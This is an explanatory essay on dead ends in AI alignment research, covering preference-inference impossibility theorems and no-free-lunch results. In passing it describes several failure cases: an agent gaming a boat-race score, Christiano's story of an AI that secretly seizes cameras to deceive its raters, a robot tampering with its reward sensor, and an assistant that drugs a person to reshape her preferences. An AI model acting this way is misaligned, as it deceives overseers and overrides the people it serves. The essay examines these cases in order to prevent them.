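# Proven Impossible or Merely Given Up: Two Kinds of Dead End in AI Alignment Research

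## What counts as a dead end in alignment research

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Developers can rarely state that intention in full, so they give a system something measurable to aim at, such as a score or the approval of human raters. The system may then do well on the measure but badly at what it stood for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a trained agent never finished the course because a bug let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles. Alignment researchers look for ways to train, check and limit AI systems that prevent such failures or help people notice them in time. This work becomes more urgent as systems take on tasks that people cannot easily check.

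Researchers have abandoned many approaches to alignment. They dropped some because someone proved that the goal was unreachable under stated assumptions, and others because the money ran out, a key person took another job, or the computers of the day were too small. People tend to say "that doesn't work" about both kinds, so a newcomer can't tell whether an approach was ruled out by a proof or merely given up.

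A line of work is a sustained attempt at one goal by one approach. It is larger than a paper, can stop and restart, and may outlive the team that began it. Debate, for example, aims to get trustworthy answers from AI systems whose work people cannot check for themselves, by having such systems argue against each other. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the hope is that true claims are in the end easier to argue for compellingly than false ones. If one laboratory dropped debate and another group took it up a year later, it would still be the same line of work. The review instead sorts the field into "research agendas", which can be grouped by similar methods, similar aims or a shared circle of leaders and collaborators, any one of which is enough. That suits a map of who is doing what, but it is too loose for judging failure, because a circle of collaborators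 cannot fail to reach a goal in the way that an approach can.

A dead end is a line of work that has stopped and that others are inclined to avoid, for whatever reason. A paused project that anyone would gladly join is not a dead end, and neither is an unpopular idea that two researchers still pursue. The definition leaves open whether people are right to stay away. That depends largely on the grounds for stopping, meaning the actual reason the work ended, which may differ from the reason people later repeat. For example, a project that closed because its funder changed priorities can, within a few years, come to be remembered as a failure.

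### An invented case

Suppose a group wants to build an AI assistant that knows a manager's wishes well enough to run her diary and make decisions on her behalf. The group insists that the assistant work out what she wants only from her past calendar, without ever asking her. This is a toy version of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what an agent wants from how it behaves.

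Explaining what the group is attempting requires three terms from that field. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation, and researchers use it to represent what an agent wants. If the manager is free at four o'clock on a Friday and her boss asks to meet then, her reward function might give −0.6 to accepting and 0.2 to declining. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each situation. Hers might be to accept every meeting before noon and refuse every meeting after three, except those with her boss. The *planner* is the step, rational or not, that turns the reward function into the policy. A perfectly rational planner would pick the highest-valued action every time. The manager's planner also includes her forgetfulness about travel time, her poor guesses about how tired she will be by Friday, and her trouble saying no.

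Armstrong and Mindermann write the relation as *p*(*R*) = *π*, where the planner *p* takes in the reward function *R* and returns the policy *π*. The group wants *R*, but the assistant can observe only *π*, or at least a sample of it, in the calendar. Because it cannot observe *p* or *R*, anything it concludes about the manager's wishes depends on what it assumes about her planning.

Some years later, someone unfamiliar with the project reads one sentence about it in a survey: "Learning a manager's wishes from her calendar does not work."

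### Four grounds for one sentence

The survey's sentence may rest on a theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that policy. The manager's calendar is therefore compatible with any set of wishes, so long as the observer assumes nothing about how she plans. Her Friday meetings with her boss may mean that she values them, or that she dreads them and cannot refuse. The proof already assumes that the observer knows the policy perfectly, so neither ten more years of calendars nor a larger model would help. If the sentence does rest on this theorem, it covers every method that meets its description, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

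A theorem of this type is an *impossibility result*, which proves that no method can reach a stated goal if certain premises hold. A *premise* is any assumption the theorem needs, including unstated ones. The premise that matters here is that the observer starts with no view about the manager's rationality or values. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a way around the result, which is to build *normative assumptions* into the inference method. These are assumptions about what counts as rational or valuable that observed behaviour cannot supply. For example, a method might assume that when the manager accepts a request at an hour she otherwise always refuses, and the request comes from the person who sets her salary, she is complying and not enjoying herself. The theorem does not apply to a method that assumes this, though the method may still fail for some other reason.

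Perhaps, though, the survey refers to one particular design. Suppose the group's assistant treated every meeting the manager accepted as one she wanted. A colleague then describes a manager who accepts all her boss's requests out of fear. The assistant would conclude that she wants these meetings and fill her Fridays with more of them. The group can see this problem without building anything. This is a *counterexample*, a case in which a proposed method fails. It refutes that method but not every similar one, such as a design that gives less weight to requests from a superior.

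The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this way of arguing a routine. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between thinking of a training algorithm and thinking of a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. One of his algorithms predicts what cameras would show if the AI carried out a given plan, has people rate the predicted videos, and then searches for plans that would rate well. In his story, the AI's model of the world is better than the raters' own, so the search can arrive at a plan that covertly takes control of the cameras and feeds them a fiction that looks better than any real future. Christiano thought this pretty likely to happen eventually but far from certain, which was enough for him to discard the algorithm as an answer to his problem. He turned to another, in which AI assistants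 help the raters spot consequences they would miss. A second story led him to discard that family of methods, and he moved on to a third. He treats the claim that alignment is impossible as a separate conclusion, to attempt only when he has run out of new algorithms and can merge the separate stories into a general one.

The sentence in the survey could also report an experiment. The group might have trained its assistant on six months of calendars from forty managers, asked them to rate its bookings, and found that a crude rule, "repeat last week", scored just as well. That is a *negative result*, meaning that a method did not do what its makers hoped under the conditions they tested. Much of its meaning lies in those conditions, and the survey's sentence omits them. It also omits the type of failure. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, proposes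 a standard form for recording the failures of AI research agents, on which each failure is classified as one of implementation, method, hypothesis, measurement or another type. Any of these could explain the calendar assistant's scores. The code may have mishandled time zones. The learning algorithm may have needed far more data per person than six months can provide. Calendars may carry too little information about what people want. Or the managers may have disliked the screen on which the bookings appeared and marked everything down. Only the third explanation comes close to what a reader would take the sentence to mean, and the scores alone cannot distinguish it from the other three. The group would have to fix the time zones, collect more data or change the questionnaire, and run the test again.

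The project may also have ended without anyone finding out anything. Three people started on the assistant and got halfway through preparing the data. Then one of them took another job, the grant ended, and the other two moved to a topic that a new funder preferred. This is an *abandoned attempt*, a line of work that stopped before anyone had shown whether it would succeed or fail. The survey's sentence is then a mistake, though an easy one to make, since the project has a name, a few early documents and no success. We do learn a little from the episode, because three competent people did not find a quick route to the goal, but much less than the word "work" suggests.

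Actual cases are often mixed. A group gets a disappointing first result and loses its funding before it can repeat the test with more data, as it normally would. It stops for lack of money, though it also has a weak negative result. Or a group loses interest in an approach and later cites a theorem that played no part in the decision, because a theorem is a more respectable reason to stop. In such cases, it helps to ask what would have had to be different for the group to carry on. If the answer is another year's salary, the project did not end because of a proof, even if the proof is sound.

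### An approach and a goal

An approach is a dead end only with respect to a particular goal, and changing either one can reopen the line of research. Sentences like the one in the survey usually name the approach clearly but leave the goal vague, so a claim that the approach fails at one goal is taken to mean that it fails in general.

The calendar case shows how much the goal matters. Suppose the group gives up on knowing what the manager wants and settles for predicting which meetings she will accept. The theorem doesn't apply to this goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, the observer knows the policy perfectly and can predict every action the person will take, but still can't determine the reward function. Learning from past behaviour is therefore hopeless for finding out what the manager wants but straightforward for predicting what she will accept. Prediction is less useful, since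 an assistant that copies the manager will also copy her bad Fridays. This is one reason researchers want the reward function, which they need when an AI system has to do better than the person it learned from or act in situations that person never met.

The group could keep the goal and change the approach, for example by letting the assistant ask the manager one question a week. This doesn't fully avoid the problem, because her answers are behaviour too. To use them, the group has to assume that she knows what she wants and says so truthfully. That is still a normative assumption, though one most people would be comfortable with.

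Christiano's discarded algorithm is a real example of this. He wanted an algorithm for which nobody can tell any plausible story of disaster, and he put the chance of finding something that looks like it meets that standard at 25 to 50 percent. Training on human ratings did not meet it. But related methods are in daily use for the more modest goal of making current models behave better. Arb Research's review estimates that more than 500 people work on improving models by optimising their outputs, mostly in the teams that refine models at the large companies. A reader who took Christiano's verdict to be about human feedback in general would have dismissed one of the busiest parts of the field.

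The *reopening condition* of a stopped line of work is the change in premises or resources that would make it worth trying again. It depends on why the work stopped. If a theorem stopped it, someone must find a premise that can reasonably be dropped. More effort or computing power would not help. Armstrong and Mindermann write that methods that infer rewards from behaviour without normative assumptions cannot establish a reasonable reward function for a human, however powerful the methods become. If a counterexample stopped the work, the condition is a design that handles the awkward case or a good argument that the case cannot arise. Christiano found that one of his own failure stories was inconsistent because it required a computer to simulate, in full physical detail, a world that contained that computer, but the difficulty returned in a more careful version of the story.

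Negative results and abandoned attempts differ from both in that the conditions for reopening them can be met without anyone noticing. Models improve, computing power gets cheaper, a funder changes its mind, or someone finds a bug in shared software, and a line of work that was worth avoiding one year may be worth another attempt three years later. A label of "does not work" that was fair when it was written can therefore become misleading, which is much less likely to happen to a proof.

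Alignment research is a small field and few people in it revisit old work, so a wrong label can stand for a long time. Wang observes that knowledge of failed work is mainly passed on informally within laboratories and circles of experts, and later researchers outside those circles have to start from what somebody wrote down. Some of these later researchers are now AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), automated researchers working on problems such as deception and flattery began each run with a literature review.

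## No-free-lunch theorems and what they close

Predicting which meetings the manager will accept looked like the easy goal because the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof already knows everything she would do. A real assistant sees only a sample of her behaviour, so it has to generalise when a new kind of request arrives. The no-free-lunch theorems, from the 1990s, seem to show that no way of generalising is better than any other. They do prove something impossible, but it is much narrower than the claim researchers often cite them for, that no general-purpose learning method can exist.

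### The prediction theorem

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume argued that however often we have seen a pattern, we have no reason to draw conclusions from it about cases we have not seen. Wolpert (1996) turned a version of this argument into no-free-lunch theorems in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*.

Wolpert's setting has a finite set of possible inputs, a finite set of labels and a *target*, the rule that gives each input its true label. A learning algorithm receives the labels of some inputs, the training set, and guesses the labels of the others. Wolpert scores it only on inputs outside the training set, so it gets no credit for memorising. Each wrong guess counts as one error. He then averages the number of errors over every possible target, with equal weight on each. That average is the same for every learning algorithm, whatever the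 training set.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simpler version that includes the average error. If there are |Y| possible labels and all targets are equally likely, every algorithm is expected to mislabel (|Y| − 1)/|Y| of the unseen inputs, which is half with two labels and nine tenths with ten. This is because the label of one input then carries no information about the label of another, just as one toss of a fair coin doesn't help predict the next. Whatever the training data, each label for an unseen input has probability 1/|Y|, so every guess is equally likely to be wrong.

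### Eight kinds of request

Suppose the assistant describes each request by three yes-or-no features: whether it comes from the manager's boss, whether it is before noon, and whether it will last more than an hour. That makes eight possible inputs, and the calendar shows the manager's decision on five of them. She accepted long and short morning meetings with her boss, and short morning meetings with other people. She refused long and short afternoon meetings with other people. Three kinds have never come up: long morning meetings with other people, and long and short afternoon meetings with her boss.

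Many prediction rules fit these five decisions perfectly. "Mornings only" predicts that she will accept the unseen kind of morning meeting and refuse the two unseen afternoon kinds. "Mornings or boss" predicts that she will accept all three. A perverse rule also fits the five decisions but predicts the opposite of "mornings only" on the unseen kinds. Her real decisions on those three kinds could go eight ways, and the table shows how many of the three each rule predicts correctly in each case.

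| Long morning, others / long afternoon, boss / short afternoon, boss | Mornings only | Mornings or boss | Perverse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept / accept / accept | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| accept / accept / refuse | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| accept / refuse / accept | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| accept / refuse / refuse | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| refuse / accept / accept | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| refuse / accept / refuse | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| refuse / refuse / accept | 1 | 1 | 2 |
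| refuse / refuse / refuse | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average, equal weights | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average, half the weight on accept / refuse / refuse | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

If the eight cases are weighted equally, every rule averages 1.5 out of 3, including rules not in the table, because any guess about one unseen kind is right in exactly four of the eight cases. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, run a similar count on three days of breakfasts, each tasty or not. There are 128 ways to predict each day's breakfast from the days before, and each of them gets all three days right in one of the eight possible histories and all three wrong in another.

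The last row of the table doesn't weight the cases equally. Half the weight goes to the case that "mornings only" predicts, and the other half is spread evenly over all eight cases. The rule's average score is now 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The five decisions in the calendar are the same as before, and only the assumption about the manager has changed. That assumption doesn't come from the calendar. If the extra weight had gone to refuse / accept / accept, the perverse rule would have averaged 2.25.

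### The search theorem

The theorem about search concerns finding the best option by trying options out. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, assume a finite set of points and a finite set of values, and they treat each way of assigning values to points as a separate problem. An algorithm looks at the points it has tried and their values, then picks a point it has not tried. Its performance can be any function of the values it has found so far, such as the lowest one. If Φ is that performance after *m* tries, *f* stands for a problem, and *A* and *B* are any two algorithms, then

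Σ_f E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *A*) = Σ_f E(Φ | *f*, *m*, *B*),

where the sum runs over every possible problem. An algorithm that always moves towards higher values is therefore no better at finding a maximum, on average, than one that always moves towards lower values. The result also holds for algorithms that choose at random. It does not cover methods such as branch and bound, which exploit the known cost structure of partial solutions, and it counts only the number of distinct points tried, so it ignores how long an algorithm takes to run.

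The theorem also holds for sums over some smaller sets of problems. In a 2003 paper, whose abstract appears on the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, Igel and Toussaint show that the algorithms tie on a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the values among the points always produces another problem in the set. The sets of problems people meet rarely have this property. Suppose the assistant is looking for the hour at which the manager is most alert, and her alertness always declines steadily from some peak. If you shuffle the hours, most of the resulting curves no longer have that shape. Igel and Toussaint also show that sets with the shuffling property make up a negligible share of all possible sets of problems.

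### What stays closed

Equal weighting poorly describes any world in which people learn. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under it, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who concluded that equal weighting amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible. On that reading, we should expect algorithms to tie.

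Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions, and he has never claimed that it describes the world. He mainly argues that structure in the world does not by itself favour any particular method, because the structure has to match the method and someone has to know that it does. He supports this with a theorem that the algorithms tie again if we average over all possible ways of weighting the problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average makes the same unexplained assumption of equal weights, now about the weightings themselves, and that it is up to Wolpert to defend it. I think they are right about the average, but Wolpert's narrower point about structure still holds. In the calendar example, we cannot choose between "mornings only" and "mornings or boss" just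 by knowing that "she has regular habits".

Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a weaker claim that needs no weights. For every *data-only* algorithm, meaning one that makes predictions from data with no other input, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. They cite a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in which the learner sees at most half of the possible inputs. For every such learner, there is a task on which its expected error exceeds a quarter but some other learner makes no errors.

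Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, goes further. His learner watches an endless sequence of zeros and ones and tries to predict each next digit. It succeeds if, from some point on, it is always right. Any method succeeds on only countably many sequences, which could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and fails on too many to list this way. Once the method has stopped making mistakes, its own predictions fix the rest of the sequence, so the finite stretch before that point determines the whole sequence, and there are only countably many finite stretches. Even if both the method and the sequence have to be computable, no method is best, because, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed, for every learning machine there is another that can learn everything the first one can and something more. Some algorithms in Belot's setting are therefore strictly better than others.

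No learner can beat all others without making assumptions about the world, and a larger model or a faster computer will not change that.

It is less clear what this means for the methods people use, such as cross-validation. A researcher using cross-validation holds back part of the data, checks which of several candidate methods predicts it best, and uses that one. Wolpert imagines a second scientist who picks the candidate that did worst. By his theorem, the two scientists have the same average error over all possible targets. Yet no one would choose the second scientist's method, and Wolpert concludes that the scientific community relies on an assumption it has never managed to write down. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that cross-validation is not a data-only algorithm. It also takes a set of candidate models as input, and we can ask it to do as well as possible given those candidates.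 By that standard it beats its reverse. This seems to me the better account of what practitioners want, though it moves the assumption into the choice of candidates rather than removing it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point about methods that prefer simpler classes of models, since the researcher's choice of classes already determines what counts as simple.

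### Simplicity as a way out

If some assumption is unavoidable, the natural candidate is that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones, a version of Occam's razor. To use this in a theorem, we need a measure of simplicity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces it. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print "1" a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the program would have to contain the record. Simple strings are rare. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, whose paper I discuss below, give the standard bound that at most a fraction 2^(1−*k*) of *n*-bit strings can be shortened by *k* bits or more. When *k* is 20, that is about two in a million.

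Lattimore and Hutter weight patterns by the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s and which gives less weight to patterns that need longer programs. They prove that under this prior some algorithm does better than guessing on the unseen inputs, provided that the number of unseen inputs stays fixed and the total number is large enough. Their proof uses the pattern in which every label is 1, which has a short program, so its weight stays above a fixed amount however many inputs there are. A pattern with 1 on all the training inputs and 0 on one of the unseen ones needs a program that specifies the exception, and its weight falls towards zero as the number of inputs grows. An algorithm can therefore beat guessing overall by answering 1 whenever all the training labels are 1, as long as it does no worse than guessing in other cases. Lattimore and Hutter call this result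 "extremely weak" because the gain may be tiny.

Their more useful result concerns an algorithm that picks the simplest pattern consistent with the training labels. When there are many inputs and a small random share of them are labelled, its error rate is at most about twice the pattern's complexity divided by the number of labelled inputs. For a pattern of 1,000 bits and 100,000 labelled inputs out of a million, that is about 2 percent. But the training inputs have to be varied. In one example, the inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary strings and the label is the first digit. If the algorithm trains only on the eight strings beginning with 0, it will probably settle on "always 0" and get the other eight wrong. The algorithm is also incomputable, because no program can find the shortest program for every object, although ordinary compression software can approximate it.

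Wolpert answers that Lattimore and Hutter assume a particular prior and then show that some algorithms do better under it, which is "completely consistent with NFL". Lattimore and Hutter would probably agree, since they write that simplicity is a bias towards certain problems and that some unequal weightings still leave all algorithms tied. But they claim that this bias is universal, in that it favours no style of structured problem over another. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) likewise holds that general learning needs only the assumption that the world has some structure, of whatever kind.

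The weak point is the phrase "some fixed programming language". Changing the language changes every complexity by at most a constant, which hardly matters for a million inputs but can change which rule is simplest for eight. In a language with a single short word for "morning or boss", that rule may be simpler than "mornings only". *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that the choice of language is therefore part of the assumption, and reports knowing of no theorem that connects the simplicity of individual models, measured this way, to good prediction. So simplicity is a way out only if the world is simple in a language like ours, which is a question of fact. It also doesn't work for every problem, since it fails to single out a person's preferences from her behaviour.

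### Evidence from real data and neural networks

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) tested whether real labels are simple. A model that predicts labels better than chance can also compress them, since likely labels need fewer bits, and the size of the compressed labels plus the compressed model gives an upper limit on the complexity of the labelling. For most of the data tables they tried, and for two standard collections of photographs, this total was far fewer bits than listing the labels one by one would take. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much. They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem, which shows that a model of limited size cannot do appreciably better than guessing on a large enough set of random labels, even if it trained on them.

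They then looked for the same preference in neural networks. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per feature, and trained image-recognition networks on the images. The networks predicted well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, and a guarantee based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed was enough to establish most of their accuracy. They also measured the probability that versions of the language model GPT-3 gave to number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas got longer, and the larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from human text, so they repeated a simpler version of the test on untrained GPT-2 models with random settings. These also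 produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would.

This is good evidence that neural networks favor the kinds of patterns found in the data people give them. But people assemble a dataset because they expect to find a pattern in it, so public datasets are easier to learn from than possible problems in general, though they may fairly represent the problems people want to solve. And a network that does well on data it was not designed for may still do worse than a method designed for that data.

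Goldblum and colleagues also dispute the belief that a human expert has to choose a method for each problem. They calculate that if a program picks the best of 100 million candidate models by testing them on 20,000 held-back examples, the winner's error on new data will, with more than 99 percent probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error in the test. The calculation assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old, but nothing about simplicity. Choosing a model this way is worthwhile because real data have structure. With random labels, the calculation would still hold, but all the candidates would score close to 50 percent and choosing among them would gain nothing.

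Wolpert's chapter came out four years before this paper, but its argument still applies. The experiments support a particular assumption about the world, and the success of a method that relies on that assumption is consistent with the theorems. Goldblum and colleagues conclude instead from the same facts that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions of which assumptions to build into a model. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) takes a position between them, arguing that readers who dismiss the theorems as technicalities are right about the theorems but miss the wider lesson that some choice always comes before the data.

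Recent work has also begun to treat the theorem's premise as a matter of degree. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) uses Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. The amount of training data that suffices for learning grows roughly with the exponential of this entropy, and that exponential can be far smaller than the number of possible data points. If the entropy is known to be small, the original theorem no longer applies, because small entropy rules out the uniform distribution it relies on. The paper also proves a no-free-lunch theorem for uneven distributions, so the obstacle shrinks as the entropy falls but does not vanish.

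### "No free lunch" as a reason to give up

According to the blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), researchers often cite Wolpert's paper without reading it, to support the claim that no single model can be best at everything. Lattimore and Hutter report that people also use the theorems to support a stronger claim, that every algorithm must be built for a particular domain.

That inference fails even if we accept its assumption that all possible worlds count equally. Under that assumption, a specialised method does no better than a general one, and neither does better than tossing a coin, which is a reason to give up on learning altogether. Rejecting the assumption leaves only the weaker result that every general method fails in some possible world, and those failures may all involve patterns that nobody will ever meet.

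Wolpert and Macready make a sound argument for specialised methods, which is that an algorithm should use what is known about its problem. This advice doesn't limit how far a general method can get, and later results count against reading it as a limit. Goldblum and colleagues describe how neural networks displaced hand-built tools for recognising images and sorting documents by topic, and how a single design, the transformer, then took over many of the tasks for which researchers had used separate kinds of network. A researcher who dropped general methods in 1997 because of the theorems would have missed one of the most productive lines of work in the field, even though the proof did not apply to it.

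The theorems are more useful for finding hidden assumptions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) compares how Bayesians and frequentists introduce theirs. A Bayesian states an assumption at the start, as a prior, and learns nothing from the data if that prior is uniform over all functions. A frequentist introduces the assumption along the way, by choosing which hypotheses to test and in what order. If someone claims that a method for predicting the manager's decisions assumes nothing about her, the theorems imply that the claim is false, and the next step is to find the assumption and ask whether it is true of her.

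A case against a particular general method has to rest on something about that method. Goldblum and colleagues, for example, note that transformers spend a bounded amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many simple algorithms that need more steps. Later researchers can learn from an objection like this what to change. Goldblum and colleagues suggest that future designs could vary the amount of computation and add external memory.

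## Why preferences cannot be read off behaviour alone

The no-free-lunch theorems matter much less once we assume that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann found that this assumption does not seem to help us work out what a person wants from what she does. They posted their paper in 2017, and it appeared the next year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. It contains a theorem, some conditional propositions, and a conjecture, and people who cite it do not always distinguish between them.

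The problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the approach behind the calendar assistant. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 to model how people and animals learn and to give artificial agents a reward function to work from.

To infer a person's preferences from her behaviour, an observer needs some assumption about how her preferences lead to her actions. Ng and Russell assumed that she behaves optimally. Many later methods assume that she is *noisily rational*, or Boltzmann-rational, meaning she picks each option with a probability that rises with its value, so she often makes small mistakes but seldom large ones. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what the observer could conclude without any such assumption.

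### Any reward function fits any policy

The person lives in an environment with a set of states, a finite set of actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and any function from reward functions to policies counts as a planner. A pair (*p*, *R*) of planner and reward function is *compatible* with the person's policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*. The observer knows the environment and the entire policy, including what the person would do in states she has not reached, and must find the pair that describes her.

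Theorem 1 is the result from the calendar example, that for any *π* and *R*, some planner *p* gives *p*(*R*) = *π*. The proof uses the planner that returns *π* for every reward function, including *R*, so the pair is compatible. The second half of the theorem is that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes it produce that policy, which is true by the definition of "can produce". Armstrong and Mindermann call both halves trivial.

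The consequence is easier to see in terms of probability. To judge how well a reward function explains a policy, the observer has to add up over all the planners the person might have:

P(*π* | *R*) = Σ_p P(*π* | *R*, *p*) P(*p*).

The last term, P(*p*), is the probability of each planner before anyone observes her behaviour. The sum cannot be calculated without it, and her behaviour does not determine it. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to another of Hume's arguments, that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. In their version, the reward function replaces "ought" and the behaviour replaces "is".

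Researchers already knew that behaviour does not fully determine the reward function, even when the planner is known. For instance, doubling every reward does not change which actions are best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves a more general version for noisily rational planners. Suppose a commuter receives a bonus whenever she arrives at a certain station and pays it back when she leaves. The two payments cancel after discounting, so she behaves as she did before. Her behaviour therefore determines the reward function only up to changes of this type, which researchers call *potential shaping*.

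Watching a person act optimally in enough different environments removes some of this older ambiguity. The ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe can remain, because a planner that ignores the reward function can do so in every environment.

### The woman who eats cake

Suppose a woman eats a slice of cake every evening and tells her friends that she wants to lose weight. Each evening, she can eat the cake or leave it. When a friend mentions her weight, she can say that she wants to lose some or that she is happy as she is. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that neither choice affects any later choice.

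One sensible explanation is that she loves cake and tells her friends what they expect to hear. Her reward function might give 0.8 to eating the cake, −0.4 to leaving it, 0.3 to saying she wants to lose weight and 0 to saying she is happy. A rational planner that takes the action with the higher reward in each case will produce her policy.

Another sensible explanation is that she means what she says but can't resist cake. Her reward function might give −0.8 to eating the cake, 0.4 to leaving it, 0.5 to saying she wants to lose weight and −0.5 to saying she is happy. Her planner adds 1.5 to the value of eating any cake in front of her. Eating then comes to 0.7, against 0.4 for leaving it, so she eats. The planner adds nothing to the value of what she says, so she answers truthfully.

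Armstrong and Mindermann add three *degenerate* pairs, which anyone can construct from the policy without knowing anything about the person:

- The indifferent pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with the planner from the proof of Theorem 1, which returns her policy regardless.
- The greedy pair has a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she actually does in each state and 0 to everything else. Its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
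- The contrary pair gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

They also show that every compatible pair has a mirror image. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what *p* would do, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). If we give −*p* the reward function −*R*, the two reversals cancel and it returns *p*(*R*), which is the dieter's policy. Her mirror image is a woman who wants to gain weight, acts as if she wanted the opposite, and has a weakness for cake.

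| Explanation | What she wants | How she plans | What an assistant serving that reward function would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake lover | Cake and an easy conversation | Rationally | Arrange more evenings with cake |
| Weak-willed dieter | To lose weight | Overvalues cake in front of her | Keep cake out of the house |
| Indifferent pair | Nothing | Follows her habits regardless | Anything, since all outcomes are equal |
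| Greedy pair | To do exactly what she does | Rationally | Leave her alone |
| Contrary pair | To do anything else | Picks the worst option every time | Stop her eating cake |
| Mirror-image dieter | To gain weight | Reverses her wishes, then overvalues cake | Bring more cake |

All six explanations predict her behaviour perfectly. If an observer initially thinks the dieter is three times as likely as the cake lover, a thousand evenings of cake will leave the odds at three to one. Wincing at the scales, buying a gym membership or writing about her diet in a diary would also be behaviour, and we can extend every row of the table to cover it.

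### Half of the worst-case regret

An assistant that doesn't know a person's reward function could look for a policy that does tolerably well under every candidate, but there is a limit to how well this can work. Armstrong and Mindermann take that limit from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see a faulty version of their reward. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. If any reading might be wrong in any way, the robot can't tell whether the shower reading is faulty or whether the shower is as good as it looks and the other readings are wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's bad planning as the same kind of fault, one that distorts how her behaviour reflects her wishes.

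The result is about *regret*, the reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for the true reward function. Whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

Suppose the assistant decides on each of thirty evenings whether to serve cake. One possible reward function gives 1 for each evening with cake and 0 for each without, and another gives the reverse. If the assistant serves cake on *n* evenings, it loses 30 − *n* points under the first function and *n* under the second. The two losses add up to 30, so no policy can guarantee a loss below 15. Serving cake on alternate evenings limits the loss to 15 under either function, while acting on only one of the functions risks losing all 30. The general proof by Everitt and colleagues also pairs each reward function with its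 reverse.

This limit applies to the worst case and assumes that every reward function is possible. It doesn't measure how likely the worst case is, so someone with good reason to doubt that the woman hates cake need not plan for thirty miserable evenings. Everitt and colleagues don't find their theorem surprising, because allowing every kind of fault removes any connection between the observed and the true reward. They then assume that some states give accurate readings and that only a limited number of the others are faulty.

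Armstrong and Mindermann describe a worse problem for assistants that can change a person's preferences as well as satisfy them. Suppose that the woman, left alone, will get 10 points of what she wants. The assistant could instead give her a drug that makes her crave something easy to supply. It thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the craving would count as her real preference, which would give her 300 points. Otherwise she would get nothing. Drugging her is worth 15 points on average, so the assistant does it. A human reader would say that the assistant had overridden her wishes, but the assistant can conclude this only if its assumptions about her make the other reading unlikely enough.

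### Why simplicity does not choose

Nobody believes that the woman does the opposite of everything she wants. But Occam's razor does not rule this explanation out if we measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, as Armstrong and Mindermann do. By that measure, the explanation is not complicated at all, even though it seems needlessly so.

Suppose the shortest program for any pair that fits her policy is 1,000,000 bits long. A short addition makes it output the policy by running the planner on the reward function, and another turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the second addition supplies a reward of zero and a planner that returns this policy whatever the reward. For the greedy pair, it supplies a reward function that checks whether an action is the one the policy prescribes, and a planner that picks the action with the highest reward. The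 contrary pair is the greedy pair with a few signs reversed. If the additions total at most 300 bits for each pair, every degenerate pair has a program of at most 1,000,300 bits. No compatible pair has a program shorter than 1,000,000 bits, so all three are within 300 bits of the minimum, which is the result in Proposition 7.

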